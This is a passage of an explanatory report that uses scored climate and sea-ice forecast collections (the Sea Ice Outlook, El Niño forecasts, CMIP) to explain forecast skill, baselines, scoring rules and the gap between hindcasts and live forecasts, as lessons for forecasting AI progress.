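# Lessons from collaborative climate and weather forecasting for predicting AI progress

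## What is a collective forecasting exercise, and how is its skill measured?

A collective forecasting exercise gathers forecasts of the same quantity from many groups, publishes them, and scores them once the outcome is known. Climate and weather researchers have run such exercises since the early 2000s, for quantities such as the temperature of the tropical Pacific Ocean and the extent of Arctic sea ice at the end of summer. Each exercise produces a combined forecast, which is often better than most of the individual forecasts. It also produces a record of how each group's forecasts compared with the outcomes. This record is arguably more important, because a single correct forecast could be due to either skill or luck. Organised forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) is newer, and its organisers face many problems that climate researchers encountered first.

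### The parts of a forecast collection

The Sea Ice Outlook has gathered predictions of Arctic sea ice every summer since 2008, and its rules show that contributors need to agree on exactly how the target is calculated. The main target is the average extent of Arctic sea ice in September, the month of the yearly minimum. The *Call for Contributions* (2025), from the organisers at the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States (ARCUS) and its partners, defines this as the total area of all grid cells with more than 15% ice cover, calculated for each day and then averaged over the month. Averaging the ice cover first and then adding up the cells would generally give a different number from the same data.

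Groups submit forecasts in monthly rounds from June to September, each with a deadline. The last round of 2025 closed on 23 September, when most of the target month was already over, so the deadline alone could not ensure that entries were real forecasts. The organisers therefore also specified the data a forecast should be based on (May to August, for that round). They did not carry forecasts over between rounds, so a group had to make an August forecast to appear in the August figures.

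Anyone may contribute to the Outlook, using physical simulations, statistics or expert judgement. ARCUS (2023) described it as an open process and "not an operational forecast", meaning that it is not a routine official product for people planning voyages. Other collections admit only invited groups that meet technical conditions. Organisers then publish the submissions with a combined forecast, which for the Outlook is the median.

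Forecasters also need to know in advance which measurement their forecasts will be scored against. The Outlook's organisers use the Sea Ice Index of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, uses another satellite index that gives slightly larger extents, so its *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) added 0.38 million square kilometres to the Outlook's forecasts before quoting them. After that adjustment, the 18 forecasts from June 2026 ranged from 4.22 to 5.18 million square kilometres. A contributor who forecast the wrong index would start with an error equal to about 40% of that range, before making any mistake about the ice. Forecasters of world events use the term "resolution" for settling a forecast by a stated rule and data source, and weather forecasters call it "verification".

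A target that is easy to score may not be the one people need. Stroeve and colleagues, in Eos in 2015, described coastal communities that ran critically short of heating fuel because an unforeseen early freeze-up had cut off their barges. A forecast of total Arctic ice extent would not have helped them, and the researchers judged that number of little use to most people who depend on ice conditions. In 2014 the Outlook's organisers also began to invite maps of where ice would remain.

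### El Niño forecasts, and two kinds of forecasting model

El Niño is a spell of unusually warm water in the central and eastern tropical Pacific, and La Niña is its cool counterpart. Both shift weather patterns around the world. Since February 2002, the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University has gathered forecasts of the cycle between them, called the El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO). By 2023 the archive held 253 monthly real-time forecasts, with 28 forecasting centres sharing their data, according to *Unraveling Two Decades of ENSO Forecasts*, a post about an analysis of the archive.

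The forecasters have agreed to predict how far the sea surface temperature departs from average in a box of ocean called Niño 3.4. *IRI Compilation of SST Forecasts for the Nino 3.4 Region* (Barnston, 2019) plots each model's predictions for nine overlapping three-month periods. One round therefore produces forecasts at several lead times, where the lead time is the interval between making a forecast and the event it concerns. Any score must be reported with its lead time, since a forecast for next month is usually much easier than one for next spring.

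The contributors use two kinds of forecasting model. Dynamical models start from an estimate of present conditions and simulate the physics forward in time. Statistical models extend relationships found in past data. For example, if warm water below the surface has usually preceded a warm surface some months later, a statistical model can use the temperature below the surface to forecast the temperature at the surface. Statistical models need much less computing power, and it is often easier to see what drives their forecasts. Some newer ones use machine learning.

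The North American Multi-Model Ensemble contains only dynamical models, from centres in the United States and Canada, and has issued global seasonal forecasts every month since August 2011. A multi-model ensemble is a set of forecasts from different models, usually summarised by their mean or median in the hope that the models' errors partly cancel. Running models side by side also exposes faults. *Team effort* (2023), a post on the ENSO Blog of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reports that in spring 2016 two of the ensemble's models showed El Niño continuing while the other five did not. When forecasters investigated, a bug turned out to have caused both odd forecasts.

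Centres that join this ensemble must supply hindcasts going back to 1982. A hindcast is a forecast of a past event, made using only data that would have been available beforehand. For example, a centre starts its model from the conditions of 1 January 1982, runs it through the year, and compares the result with what happened. With some thirty years of hindcasts, forecasters can identify a model's habitual errors, such as running too warm, and subtract them from its later forecasts. A real-time forecast is recorded before anyone knows the outcome. It is a stricter test than a hindcast because developers know the past, and that knowledge can shape the model, even unintentionally. *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?*, by a NOAA forecaster, describes real-time forecasts as the purest test of a model but much rarer than hindcasts.

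### Forecasts and conditional projections

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is the largest coordinated effort in climate modelling. For four decades, its modelling centres have run the same experiments with the same inputs so that researchers can see where the models differ. The project mostly does not make forecasts in the sense used here. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 centres to contribute to its seventh phase. The centres will simulate the future under seven scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, which range from a rollback of current climate policies to very rapid cuts and are explicitly not predictions.

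The result is a conditional projection of how temperatures will change if emissions follow a given path, whereas a forecast estimates what will actually happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes the two because a projection depends on assumptions "that may or may not be realised", according to the definition in CEOS's glossary entry *Climate Projection*.

The difference matters for scoring because a projection has not failed when emissions take a different path from the one it assumed. The researchers who designed the new scenarios now consider the highest emissions path of CMIP's previous phase implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. That judgement is about economics and politics, and it leaves open whether the climate models would have got the temperatures right under those emissions. Researchers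 can check the models in other ways, mainly by simulating the climate since 1850 and comparing the results with observations. CMIP also includes some ten-year prediction experiments.

### Skill means beating a baseline

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to the outcomes. Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline, a simple reference forecast that a serious forecast should beat. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists with an online guide to checking forecasts, points out that forecasts may be more accurate in one case than another simply because the weather was easier to forecast, so accuracy alone does not show skill.

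The long-term average is the most familiar baseline. The classical averaging period is 30 years, a World Meteorological Organization convention that the IPCC's *Glossary* repeats. This baseline suits a quantity that fluctuates around a stable level, but it is far too easy to beat when there is a strong trend. Stroeve and colleagues put the loss of September Arctic ice at 86,000 square kilometres a year. The average of the last 30 years lags about 15 years behind the present, so at that rate it is about 1.3 million square kilometres too high.

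A persistence forecast predicts no change from the latest value. It can be hard to beat a day ahead but is usually weak many months ahead. A trend baseline extends the past trend to the date in question, most simply with a straight line, and uses no other information about the current year.

Damped persistence adds that missing information. It starts from the trend and carries today's departure from it forward, shrunk by how strongly such departures have lasted in the past:

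$$\text{forecast} = \text{trend value} + r \times \frac{s_{\text{target}}}{s_{\text{now}}} \times \text{today's departure}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, over past years, between departures at this time of year and departures at the target date, and the two $s$ terms are the standard deviations (typical sizes) of those departures. Suppose, for illustration, that the ice on 1 July is 0.4 million square kilometres below its trend, $r$ is 0.5, and September departures are typically 1.5 times as large as those in early July. The baseline forecast for September is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 million square kilometres below the trend. If early July departures were uncorrelated with September departures, $r$ would be zero and the forecast would be the same as the trend baseline.

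All this can be done in a spreadsheet, yet it performs well. In *Spatial Damped Anomaly Persistence of the Sea-Ice Edge as a Benchmark*, Niraula and Goessling (2021) built a version that forecasts the position of the ice edge. It had more skill than most of the models in an international database of forecasts made weeks to months ahead.

### The scores

For forecasts of a number, the usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Take each forecast $x_i$, subtract the outcome $y_i$, square the difference, average over all $N$ forecasts to get the mean squared error (MSE), and take the square root:

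$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts whose squared errors add up to 100, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 10 and its square root (RMSE) is 3.2°C. On one of those days the forecast was 5°C and the outcome was −1°C, which accounts for 36 of the 100. Because errors are squared, large misses count disproportionately. This is appropriate if users worry most about large misses, but it can also encourage forecasters to be cautious.

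The skill score compares the MSE with that of the baseline on the same cases:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. In an invented example, if a set of sea ice forecasts has an RMSE of 0.48 million square kilometres and the baseline has an RMSE of 0.54 million, the score is 1 − 0.48²/0.54², or about 0.21. The forecasts' mean squared error is about a fifth smaller than the baseline's, though their RMSE is only 11% smaller.

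An accurate forecast can have no skill. Suppose (again an invented case) that forecasts of the midday temperature on a tropical island have an RMSE of only 0.5°C. If the temperature there changes so little that repeating yesterday's value also gives an RMSE of 0.5°C, the skill score is 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0. The ten temperature forecasts above have a much larger RMSE, 3.2°C, but the temperature they were predicting varied between −1 and 24°C. Forecasting 14°C every day, the long-term average that the working group assumes, would have given an MSE of about 51, so the ten forecasts have a skill score of 0.80.

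The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2025) put the chance of La Niña in the last three months of 2025 at 65% in its October issue. A 65% forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.65² = 0.42 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. For an event that happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always answers 0% gets a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent but reflects no insight. Replacing the MSEs in the skill formula with Brier scores corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a baseline, usually the event's long-run frequency.

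Calibration, which weather forecasters call reliability, is a separate property. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Calibration isn't sufficient on its own, since a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but never distinguish a wet day from a dry one. Skill scores are also unstable when there are few cases, and a target such as September sea ice adds only one case a year.

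### What people forecast about AI

People who forecast AI progress ask about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. Forecasters also ask when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing a given job as well as the people who now do it, and how likely it is to cause particular harms. Climate and weather collections are a natural comparison because in both fields several groups with different methods forecast the same uncertain quantity, often one with a strong trend, and an organiser can record their answers and score them later. The comparison works best for benchmark scores and time horizons, where a measurement may arrive within months. It works less well for distant milestones and rare harms, and many statements about AI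 depend on assumptions about investment or regulation, which makes them more like CMIP's projections than the Outlook's forecasts. But the climate collections have years of scored forecasts, including many that failed to beat a simple baseline.

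## Has the Sea Ice Outlook beaten simple baselines?

The Sea Ice Outlook has been roughly as accurate as damped persistence, a baseline that assumes part of the ice's current departure from its trend will last until September. The Outlook's median forecast was somewhat better than this baseline in June and no better in July or August, and individual forecasts were generally worse. The Outlook does better against cruder baselines, but September ice has hardly declined since 2007, and over the last ten years the average of recent Septembers would have been about as accurate as the Outlook's June median.

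### How the Outlook began

In September 2007, Arctic sea ice surprised researchers by shrinking far below any earlier extent in the satellite record. *Predicting September sea ice* (Stroeve, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the Outlook to workshops held in Palisades, New York, the following March. The Study of Environmental Arctic Change, a US research programme, ran the first rounds that summer. According to *400 predictions* (Hamilton and Stroeve, 2016), the organisers chose the word "outlook" because anyone could contribute, using any method.

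At first the organisers held rounds in June, July and August. In 2021 they added one in early September to see whether forecasts would converge on the right answer at very short lead times. They sort the entries into dynamical, statistical, mixed and heuristic, where "heuristic" covers everything else, such as expert guesses and office polls. Contributors sent 39 forecasts in 2008 and more than 100 a year from 2015, but the numbers have since fallen substantially.

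In 2008, the Outlook's first summer, the outcome was 4.72 million square kilometres, well within the middle half of the July forecasts. In 2009 it was 5.38 million, and all 41 forecasts were too low.

### Fifteen years against damped persistence

*Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022* (Blanchard-Wrigglesworth, Bushuk and colleagues, 2023) scored all 1,294 forecasts from the Outlook's first 15 years against two baselines, a straight trend line through every September since 1979 and damped persistence. For each year, both baselines were calculated from earlier years and the ice on the starting date, so neither used information that a contributor lacked.

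Damped persistence becomes harder to beat as the summer goes on because the current ice becomes a better guide to September. Suppose that in an invented year the trend line puts September at 4.6 million square kilometres, and on 1 June the ice is 0.3 million below its trend for that date. If early June departures from trend have a correlation of 0.2 with September departures, and September departures are typically twice as large, the baseline subtracts 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.12 and forecasts 4.48. By 1 August the ice is 0.5 million below trend, the correlation is 0.8, and September departures are typically 1.2 times as large as those at the start of August. The baseline now subtracts 0.8 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.48 and forecasts 4.12.

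Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues concluded that the Outlook's June median was slightly better than damped persistence and that its July and August medians did not beat it. The median's RMSE was 0.48 million square kilometres in June, 0.52 in July and 0.36 in August. They give the RMSE of damped persistence to one decimal place, as 0.6 for 1 June and 0.4 for 1 August. The June median's skill score is 0.36 if the baseline's unrounded RMSE was 0.60, but 0.24 if it was 0.55. The August figures are too close to tell which was lower before rounding.

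The July median was also no more accurate than the June one. With only 15 summers, the gap between 0.48 and 0.52 could easily be chance, but an extra month of observations should have visibly reduced the error if contributors were using them well.

Individual forecasts did worse than the median. Dynamical and statistical entries had RMSEs of 0.5 to 0.7 million square kilometres, with the statistical ones slightly ahead, and neither type beat damped persistence in every round. Single models can do much worse. The Met Office's *Arctic sea ice forecasts* lists forecasts from its own dynamical model, which it calls experimental, beside the Outlook's medians. From 2010 to 2024, the Met Office's June forecasts had an RMSE of about 0.94 million, compared with 0.50 million for the June medians in the same table. In June 2024, its model forecast 3.1 million, and the outcome was 4.36 million.

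All these errors were larger than researchers had expected from hindcasts.

### Cruder baselines and different methods

The Outlook had earlier passed an easier test, which did not include damped persistence. Hamilton and Stroeve compared the July medians for 2008 to 2015 with a straight trend line, a curved trend line, and the previous year's value. The skill scores below are calculated from their RMSEs.

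| Forecast, 2008–2015 | RMSE (million km²) | Median absolute error (million km²) | Outlook's skill score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook, July median | 0.696 | 0.432 | – |
| Straight trend line | 0.721 | 0.503 | 0.07 |
| Curved (quadratic) trend | 0.739 | 0.480 | 0.11 |
| Last year's value | 0.816 | 0.555 | 0.27 |

The Outlook beat all three baselines, but it beat the straight line only narrowly. The hardest baseline to beat depends on the score, because the straight line has the lowest RMSE of the three and the curve has the lowest median error. Two summers, 2012 and 2013, account for roughly 70% of the Outlook's total squared error over the eight years. In 2012 the July median was about 4.6 million square kilometers and the outcome was 3.62 million. In 2013 the median was about 4.0 million and the outcome was 5.35 million. Later averages look better partly because they spread the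 same two misses over more summers.

Hamilton and Stroeve also tested whether some methods did better than others, using 484 individual forecasts. They separated the dynamical models that simulated the atmosphere as well as the ice and ocean from those that did not. They estimated how the typical error varied with year, month and method, using a regression that very large misses do not distort. Compared with heuristic forecasts, statistical forecasts were closer to the outcome by about 0.15 million square kilometres and models that included the atmosphere by about 0.17 million, while models with only ice and ocean had no clear advantage. When they left out 55 entries from the general public, the advantages shrank to between 0.10 and 0.13 million and were no longer statistically significant. So part of the apparent benefit of formal methods came from the inaccuracy of some public guesses.

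Errors depended far more on the year than on the month the forecast was made. Typical errors were about 0.7 million square kilometres larger in 2013 than in 2014, whichever method people used. August forecasts had errors less than 0.1 million square kilometres smaller than June forecasts, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### Why some years are difficult

The ice is hardest to predict in years when it departs sharply from its trend. Stroeve and colleagues found that in the Outlook's first six summers, the July median's error had a correlation of 0.90 with the ice's departure from a smooth trend curve. The relationship was weaker over the full 15 years, when departures from a linear trend accounted for 46% of the variation in the June median's errors.

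A trend baseline's error is the gap between the actual ice extent and the trend, so contributors can show skill against it only by anticipating some of that gap. If their errors grow almost as much as the gap does, they are anticipating very little of it, and their forecasts are little better than the trend line, despite taking more work to produce.

Unpredictable summer weather probably explains only part of the error in the June forecasts. A large storm in early August 2012 broke up the ice and pushed some of it into warmer water, and in 2013 persistent low pressure kept much of the Arctic Ocean cool. Nobody can forecast such weather in June. But when Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues compared the June errors with a measure of how far each summer's air circulation favoured or opposed melting, the higher of their two correlations was 0.54. Squaring it suggests that circulation accounts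 for about 30% of the variation in errors.

Some of the rest may come from the models' starting conditions. Groups that reported theirs broadly agreed on where there was ice, which satellites measure well, but disagreed widely on how thick it was. Models that started with a larger volume of ice also tended to forecast more ice in September. Better thickness measurements might therefore help, although in earlier controlled experiments the models' forecasts still differed after researchers gave them all the same thickness.

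Contributors were also too confident. In July 2012, 15 of them gave an uncertainty range, and the outcome fell outside 11 of those ranges. In July 2013, the outcome fell outside 13 of 16. Stroeve and colleagues caution that the ranges were of different kinds, so one cannot say exactly how many misses to expect. The misses in a given year were also not independent, because everyone was forecasting the same summer. Still, well-calibrated forecasters should have done better in at least one of the two years.

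### Anchoring on last year's ice

From 2008 to 2022, the Outlook's median forecast had a correlation of 0.86 with the previous September's ice extent, but only 0.27 with the extent that contributors were trying to forecast.

Once the trend is removed, the correlation between one September's ice extent and the next is only 0.13, so there is little reason for forecasters to stay so close to the previous year's value. Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues checked whether the swings of 2012 and 2013 had produced this pattern, but without those years the forecasts' correlation with the previous year's extent was still 0.77. The pattern appears in both statistical and dynamical forecasts. It is surprising in the dynamical ones, because there is no obvious reason why a physical simulation would return to last year's number, and the researchers know of no satisfactory explanation.

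There is a plausible explanation for 2013, at least. Hamilton and Stroeve report that contributors expected another low year because the record melt of 2012 had removed much of the thick, older ice. Thin ice does melt more easily, but the share of thin, first-year ice in March was little help in predicting whether the following September's extent would be above or below its long-term trend. The correlation between the two was −0.75, largely because both had been trending for 35 years, and any two series with strong trends will correlate. When Stroeve and colleagues removed the trends, almost no correlation remained.

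### Forecasts made when September had begun

Forecasts in the new September round should have been easy, since contributors could already see how much ice was left on 31 August. For 2021, Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues built a baseline for these forecasts. They started with the extent on 31 August 2021 and added the daily changes from one past September at a time, from 1987 to 2020. Each year gave one possible outcome for September 2021, and the outcomes ranged from 4.9 to 5.4 million square kilometres.

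Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were below that range, so they could be right only if the ice disappeared faster in September than in any of those earlier years. The outcome was 4.91 million, at the bottom of the range. An entry of 4.8 million would therefore have missed only slightly, but the lowest entry was 3.8 million. The median missed by 0.34 million, which was less than the August round's 0.52 million but more than the researchers expected from damped persistence.

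Some dynamical models probably erred because they started from the wrong amount of ice, and some statistical forecasters may not have used the latest daily observations. The 2022 entries were better, ranging from 4.49 to 5.12 million square kilometers around an outcome of 4.87, although several were again below the range that past Septembers implied. A baseline is useful for scoring forecasts, but contributors could also have used one to notice, before the outcome was known, that something was wrong with theirs.

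### The combined forecast does better on maps

The Outlook's maps give the probability of ice at each location. Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues scored them by calculating the Brier score at every point and adding up the results over the area of the Arctic, which gives a total in square kilometres, where lower is better. This method is stricter than scoring forecasts of total extent, where predicting too much ice north of Alaska can cancel out predicting too little north of Siberia.

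Individual maps had an average error of about 1.0 million square kilometres in June and 0.8 million in August. A baseline that extended the local trend at each point had an error of 0.8 million, so the average contributor did not beat it in either month. The combined map clearly did, with errors of 0.6 million in June and 0.4 million in August. Between 2014 and 2022, a growing share of individual maps beat the baseline, though the share varied a lot from year to year.

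This is the strongest result in the Outlook's favour, but the baseline was fairly weak. The researchers did not test the maps against a spatial version of damped persistence such as Niraula and Goessling's.

### The trend that stopped

The comparisons so far use baselines that assume a steady long-term decline. But in 2016, Hamilton and Stroeve found that a downward-bending curve fitted September ice extent from 1979 to 2015 significantly better than a straight line, which suggested that the loss was speeding up.

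The decline had almost stopped. According to the Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2025), September extent fell by only 0.02 million square kilometres per decade from 2007 to 2025. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, also finds no significant trend since 2007. The ice has not recovered, since every September from 2007 on has had less ice than any September before 2007. But the straight line kept falling while the extent barely changed. A forecaster who kept extending the curve fitted in 2016 would have been even further off.

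The 2025 season shows how this affects scores. The June forecasts from 27 contributors had a median of 4.35 million square kilometres (Bushuk, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025, *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report*). The statistical and dynamical medians were both close to the previous year's extent, much as in earlier summers. The median of 22 July forecasts was 4.27 million (Bhatt, Meier and colleagues, 2025, *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report*). Three forecasts in each round predicted a record low. The September mean was 4.75 million, according to NOAA, so the June median was 0.40 million too low and the July median was 0.48 million too low.

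Contributors' forecasts thus moved in the wrong direction between June and July. In late June and early July, total extent was at or near a record low for the date, but mainly because of low ice in Hudson and Baffin Bays, which is a poor guide to how much ice will survive in the central Arctic. The median of the statistical forecasts fell from 4.39 to 4.25 million square kilometers. The dynamical median rose from 4.35 to 4.50 million, closer to the truth, although fewer groups took part in July. The Met Office also made simple statistical forecasts from the ice's current departure from trend, a method similar to damped persistence, and these stayed far too low until mid-August.

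The trend line did worse than any of these medians. On the European satellite index that the Met Office uses, the September 2025 extent was 0.81 million square kilometres above the long-term trend line and 1.51 million below the 1981–2010 average. A forecast with the June median's error of 0.40 million would therefore look skilful against either baseline. Repeating the September 2024 extent would have given an error of 0.39 million, so the June median had no skill against that baseline.

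An even simpler alternative is to assume that the ice has levelled off and forecast the average of every September since 2007. The table compares this flat average with the Outlook's June medians over ten years, using outcomes mostly from the Met Office's list. Each average includes only the years before the forecast year.

| September | Outlook, June median (million km²) | Average since 2007 (million km²) | Outcome (million km²) |
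|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.3 | 4.76 | 4.7 |
| 2017 | 4.4 | 4.75 | 4.8 |
| 2018 | 4.6 | 4.75 | 4.7 |
| 2019 | 4.4 | 4.75 | 4.32 |
| 2020 | 4.3 | 4.72 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 4.37 | 4.67 | 4.92 |
| 2022 | 4.57 | 4.68 | 4.78 |
| 2023 | 4.54 | 4.69 | 4.37 |
| 2024 | 4.48 | 4.67 | 4.36 |
| 2025 | 4.35 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| **RMSE** | **0.31** | **0.31** | |

The June median and the flat average have the same RMSE, so the median's skill score against that average is about zero. The same forecasts score about 0.33 against last year's value, a weaker baseline with an RMSE of 0.38 million over the same decade.

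However, the flat average has an unfair advantage because its starting year, 2007, was chosen with hindsight. A forecaster in 2016 had nine Septembers of data suggesting that the ice had levelled off, but also a published analysis in which the decline appeared to be accelerating. The comparison shows that a simple method could match the Outlook's recent accuracy, but not that anyone could have known in 2016 which simple method to use.

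The next summer was similar. The median forecast in June 2026 was about 4.45 million square kilometres, after removing the Met Office's adjustment. The Met Office's simple methods gave very wide ranges. In July, one ran from 3.74 to 5.51 million, slightly wider than the span of September extents since 2007. By August, that range had narrowed only to 4.05–5.39 million, according to the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic & Antarctic sea ice* (2026).

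*"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026), from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), describes a cool, stormy summer over the Arctic Ocean. The ice reached its lowest daily extent, 4.60 million square kilometres, on 12 September, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). That matched the 2025 minimum. The September mean cannot be lower than the month's lowest day, so the June median was at least 0.15 million too low. If the mean exceeded the minimum by as much as in 2025, it was about 4.75 million, and the June median was 0.3 million too low. The flat average would have given 4.66 million.

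The Outlook's organisers have already moved towards a more recent baseline. In their June 2025 report, Bushuk and colleagues measured past departures from a trend fitted only to 2005–2024. A trend fitted to fewer years adapts sooner to change, but a few unusual years can skew it. Forecasts based on the flat average will start to be too high if the September decline resumes. Between 2007 and 2025 the ice kept shrinking in every month except September, by 0.49 million square kilometres per decade in October, and climate models indicate that the Arctic will eventually lose its summer ice as greenhouse gases accumulate.

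## Why do forecasts score better on past data than in real time?

Many sea ice models beat damped persistence months ahead in hindcasts, but most of the live forecasts that groups sent to the Sea Ice Outlook did not. The most likely reasons are that groups tend to publish hindcasts from their better models, know how to correct those models' systematic errors, and start the models from data that arrive too late for a live forecast. El Niño forecasts show a similar gap, although a decade that was unusually hard to predict explains part of it.

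### A like-for-like comparison

Studies of individual sea ice models had used different years and different scores, so nobody could say how good the models were as a group. When Outlook contributors met in 2021, many asked for a direct comparison. In *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice*, Bushuk, Ali and colleagues (2024) compared 17 statistical models, 17 dynamical models and one heuristic forecast. They asked for hindcasts starting on the first of each month from June to September and scored them over 2001–2020, though some groups could supply only part of that period.

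After the researchers removed the trends, the median hindcast had a correlation with September ice extent of 0.79 from 1 June, 0.86 from 1 July, 0.92 from 1 August and 0.99 from 1 September. Individual models did less well, and an early abstract of the study, *A multi-model comparison of September Arctic sea ice seasonal prediction skill* (2022), gave expected correlations of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Nearly all the models beat damped persistence from June and July, and slightly more than half did from August. Most did worse than damped persistence from 1 September, when its correlation was 0.98.

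The heuristic forecast came from an office pool among scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and the University of Colorado. It is unusual in the set because its entries were guesses people actually made each June from 2008 to 2021. The guesses had no skill. Their detrended correlation was −0.39, which is compatible with chance over 14 summers.

### What the correlation leaves out

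Detrending prevents forecasters from getting a high correlation merely by knowing that the ice was declining. The researchers fitted one straight line to the observed September extents and another to each model's forecasts from a given starting date, and then correlated what was left:

$$r = \frac{\sum p'_i\, o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum p_i'^2 \sum o_i'^2}}$$

Here $p'_i$ is the forecast's departure from its own line in year $i$, and $o'_i$ is the ice's departure from its line. The correlation is high if the forecasts are above their line in the years when the ice is above its line. Constant errors and the overall size of the forecast departures don't affect it, so a model that was always a million square kilometres too low, or that doubled every departure, could still have a perfect correlation.

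Both faults increase the RMSE. A formula that Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic skill of ENSO predictions from the North American Multimodel Ensemble*, used to diagnose El Niño models shows by how much:

$$\text{skill score} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{m_f - m_o}{s_o}\right)^2$$

The $s$ terms are the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, and the $m$ terms are their averages. The baseline is the average outcome, which for detrended data is the trend line fitted to the whole period. With a correlation of 0.79, the skill score can be at most 0.62. It is 0.58 if the forecasts vary as much as the ice does. If they are also too low on average by half a standard deviation (about 0.27 million square kilometres), it falls to 0.33.

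Forecasts with weaker correlations lose their skill more easily when they vary too much. Forecasters often treat a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold for a useful forecast, but a model with that correlation has a skill score of zero if its forecasts vary as much as the ice does. Halving the forecasts' departures from the trend would raise the score to 0.25, the maximum for that correlation.

The model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was the strongest dynamical model in the sea ice comparison, yet its June forecasts of local ice cover had a larger RMSE than the trend line did. Bushuk and colleagues think the larger error came mostly from a consistent bias that the model's developers could subtract.

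Some of the apparent conflict between hindcasts and live forecasts comes from comparing correlations in one study with RMSEs in another. But when the researchers scored both medians the same way, the hindcasts were still considerably better.

### Seven possible explanations

The hindcasts and live forecasts covered different years, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between them, which remained when Bushuk and colleagues compared both over 2008–2021. The choice of years does affect the results, because some years are easier to forecast than others. Over 1993–2021, the median hindcast's correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, somewhat lower than over 2001–2020.

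Many groups have also changed their models since the Outlook began. Suppose a group entered a crude model in 2010, replaced it in 2018, and later used the new model to produce a hindcast for 2010. The hindcast should be better than the live forecast, even if neither has an unfair advantage. The natural check is to compare live forecasts and hindcasts from the same model, but few groups have entered an unchanged model for more than five years.

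A third possible reason is selection. Groups volunteered for the comparison, so those with poor hindcasts may have chosen not to take part, whereas anyone can enter the live Outlook without knowing how good their method is. Most of the gap in errors came from 2008 to 2014, when the Outlook had fewer entries and a notable share of them were heuristic.

A method can also score well on past data by luck, and researchers tend to select the methods that score well. In the slides *Skill of Real-time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions during 2002-2011*, Barnston, Tippett and colleagues calculated that with nine years of data, a method with no skill has a 2.5% chance of a correlation above 0.66. If researchers try 40 such methods, they should expect about one to do that well, and it is the one they are most likely to publish. With 30 years of data, a method with no skill has the same chance of a correlation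 above only 0.36.

Bias correction, the removal of a model's consistent errors, gives hindcasts a more legitimate advantage. A group without hindcasts may not know that its model always predicts 0.5 million square kilometres too little ice, and will probably keep submitting forecasts that are too low. Adding a constant to correct the bias reduces the model's RMSE and can change the median of several models, though it doesn't change the model's own correlation.

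Some ship measurements of temperature and salinity below the ocean surface arrive too late for a live forecast, and satellite data undergo more thorough quality checks later. A group that hindcasts the summer of 2010 can therefore start from a better estimate of conditions on 1 June 2010 than anyone had that day.

Hindcasts can also accidentally use information from after the date they are predicting, which machine learning researchers call data leakage. For example, a developer might adjust a simulation until it reproduces the observed ice decline up to 2020, and then use it to "predict" 2012. The statistical groups trained their models only on earlier years, but they could still have chosen a method because it worked well on the years they later hindcast. Tests of AI models on past forecasting questions can have the same problem.

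Finally, if the ice itself has become harder to predict, for instance because thinner ice moves more easily in the wind, hindcast errors should have grown. Bushuk and colleagues found no significant trend in these errors since 1990, for any starting date.

They think the most likely causes are selection, bias correction and systematic differences such as late data, and that changes in predictability are unlikely to be the main cause. This is informed speculation, because they could not measure how much each contributed. They suggest using only models that have done well in hindcasts and correcting those models' known errors. This should improve live forecasts, but by less than the hindcasts imply, because some of the selected models will have done well by luck.

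### How a routine correction uses the future

*Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) measured how one kind of leakage affects the scores of El Niño forecasts. It scored nine dynamical models on 1999–2016 after correcting their average errors by two different methods. The "fair" method estimated each model's average error from 1982–1998. The "unfair" method, which is common in published studies, estimated it from the test years. A live forecaster could not do this because those years would not have happened yet.

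The choice of correction mattered because the models' errors had changed between the two periods. With the fair correction, one model's six-month forecasts were about 1°C too warm on average, about twice the 0.5°C departure that is enough to count as El Niño. The unfair correction removed nearly all of this error. For four of the models, it brought the six-month forecast closer to the outcome about 80% of the time.

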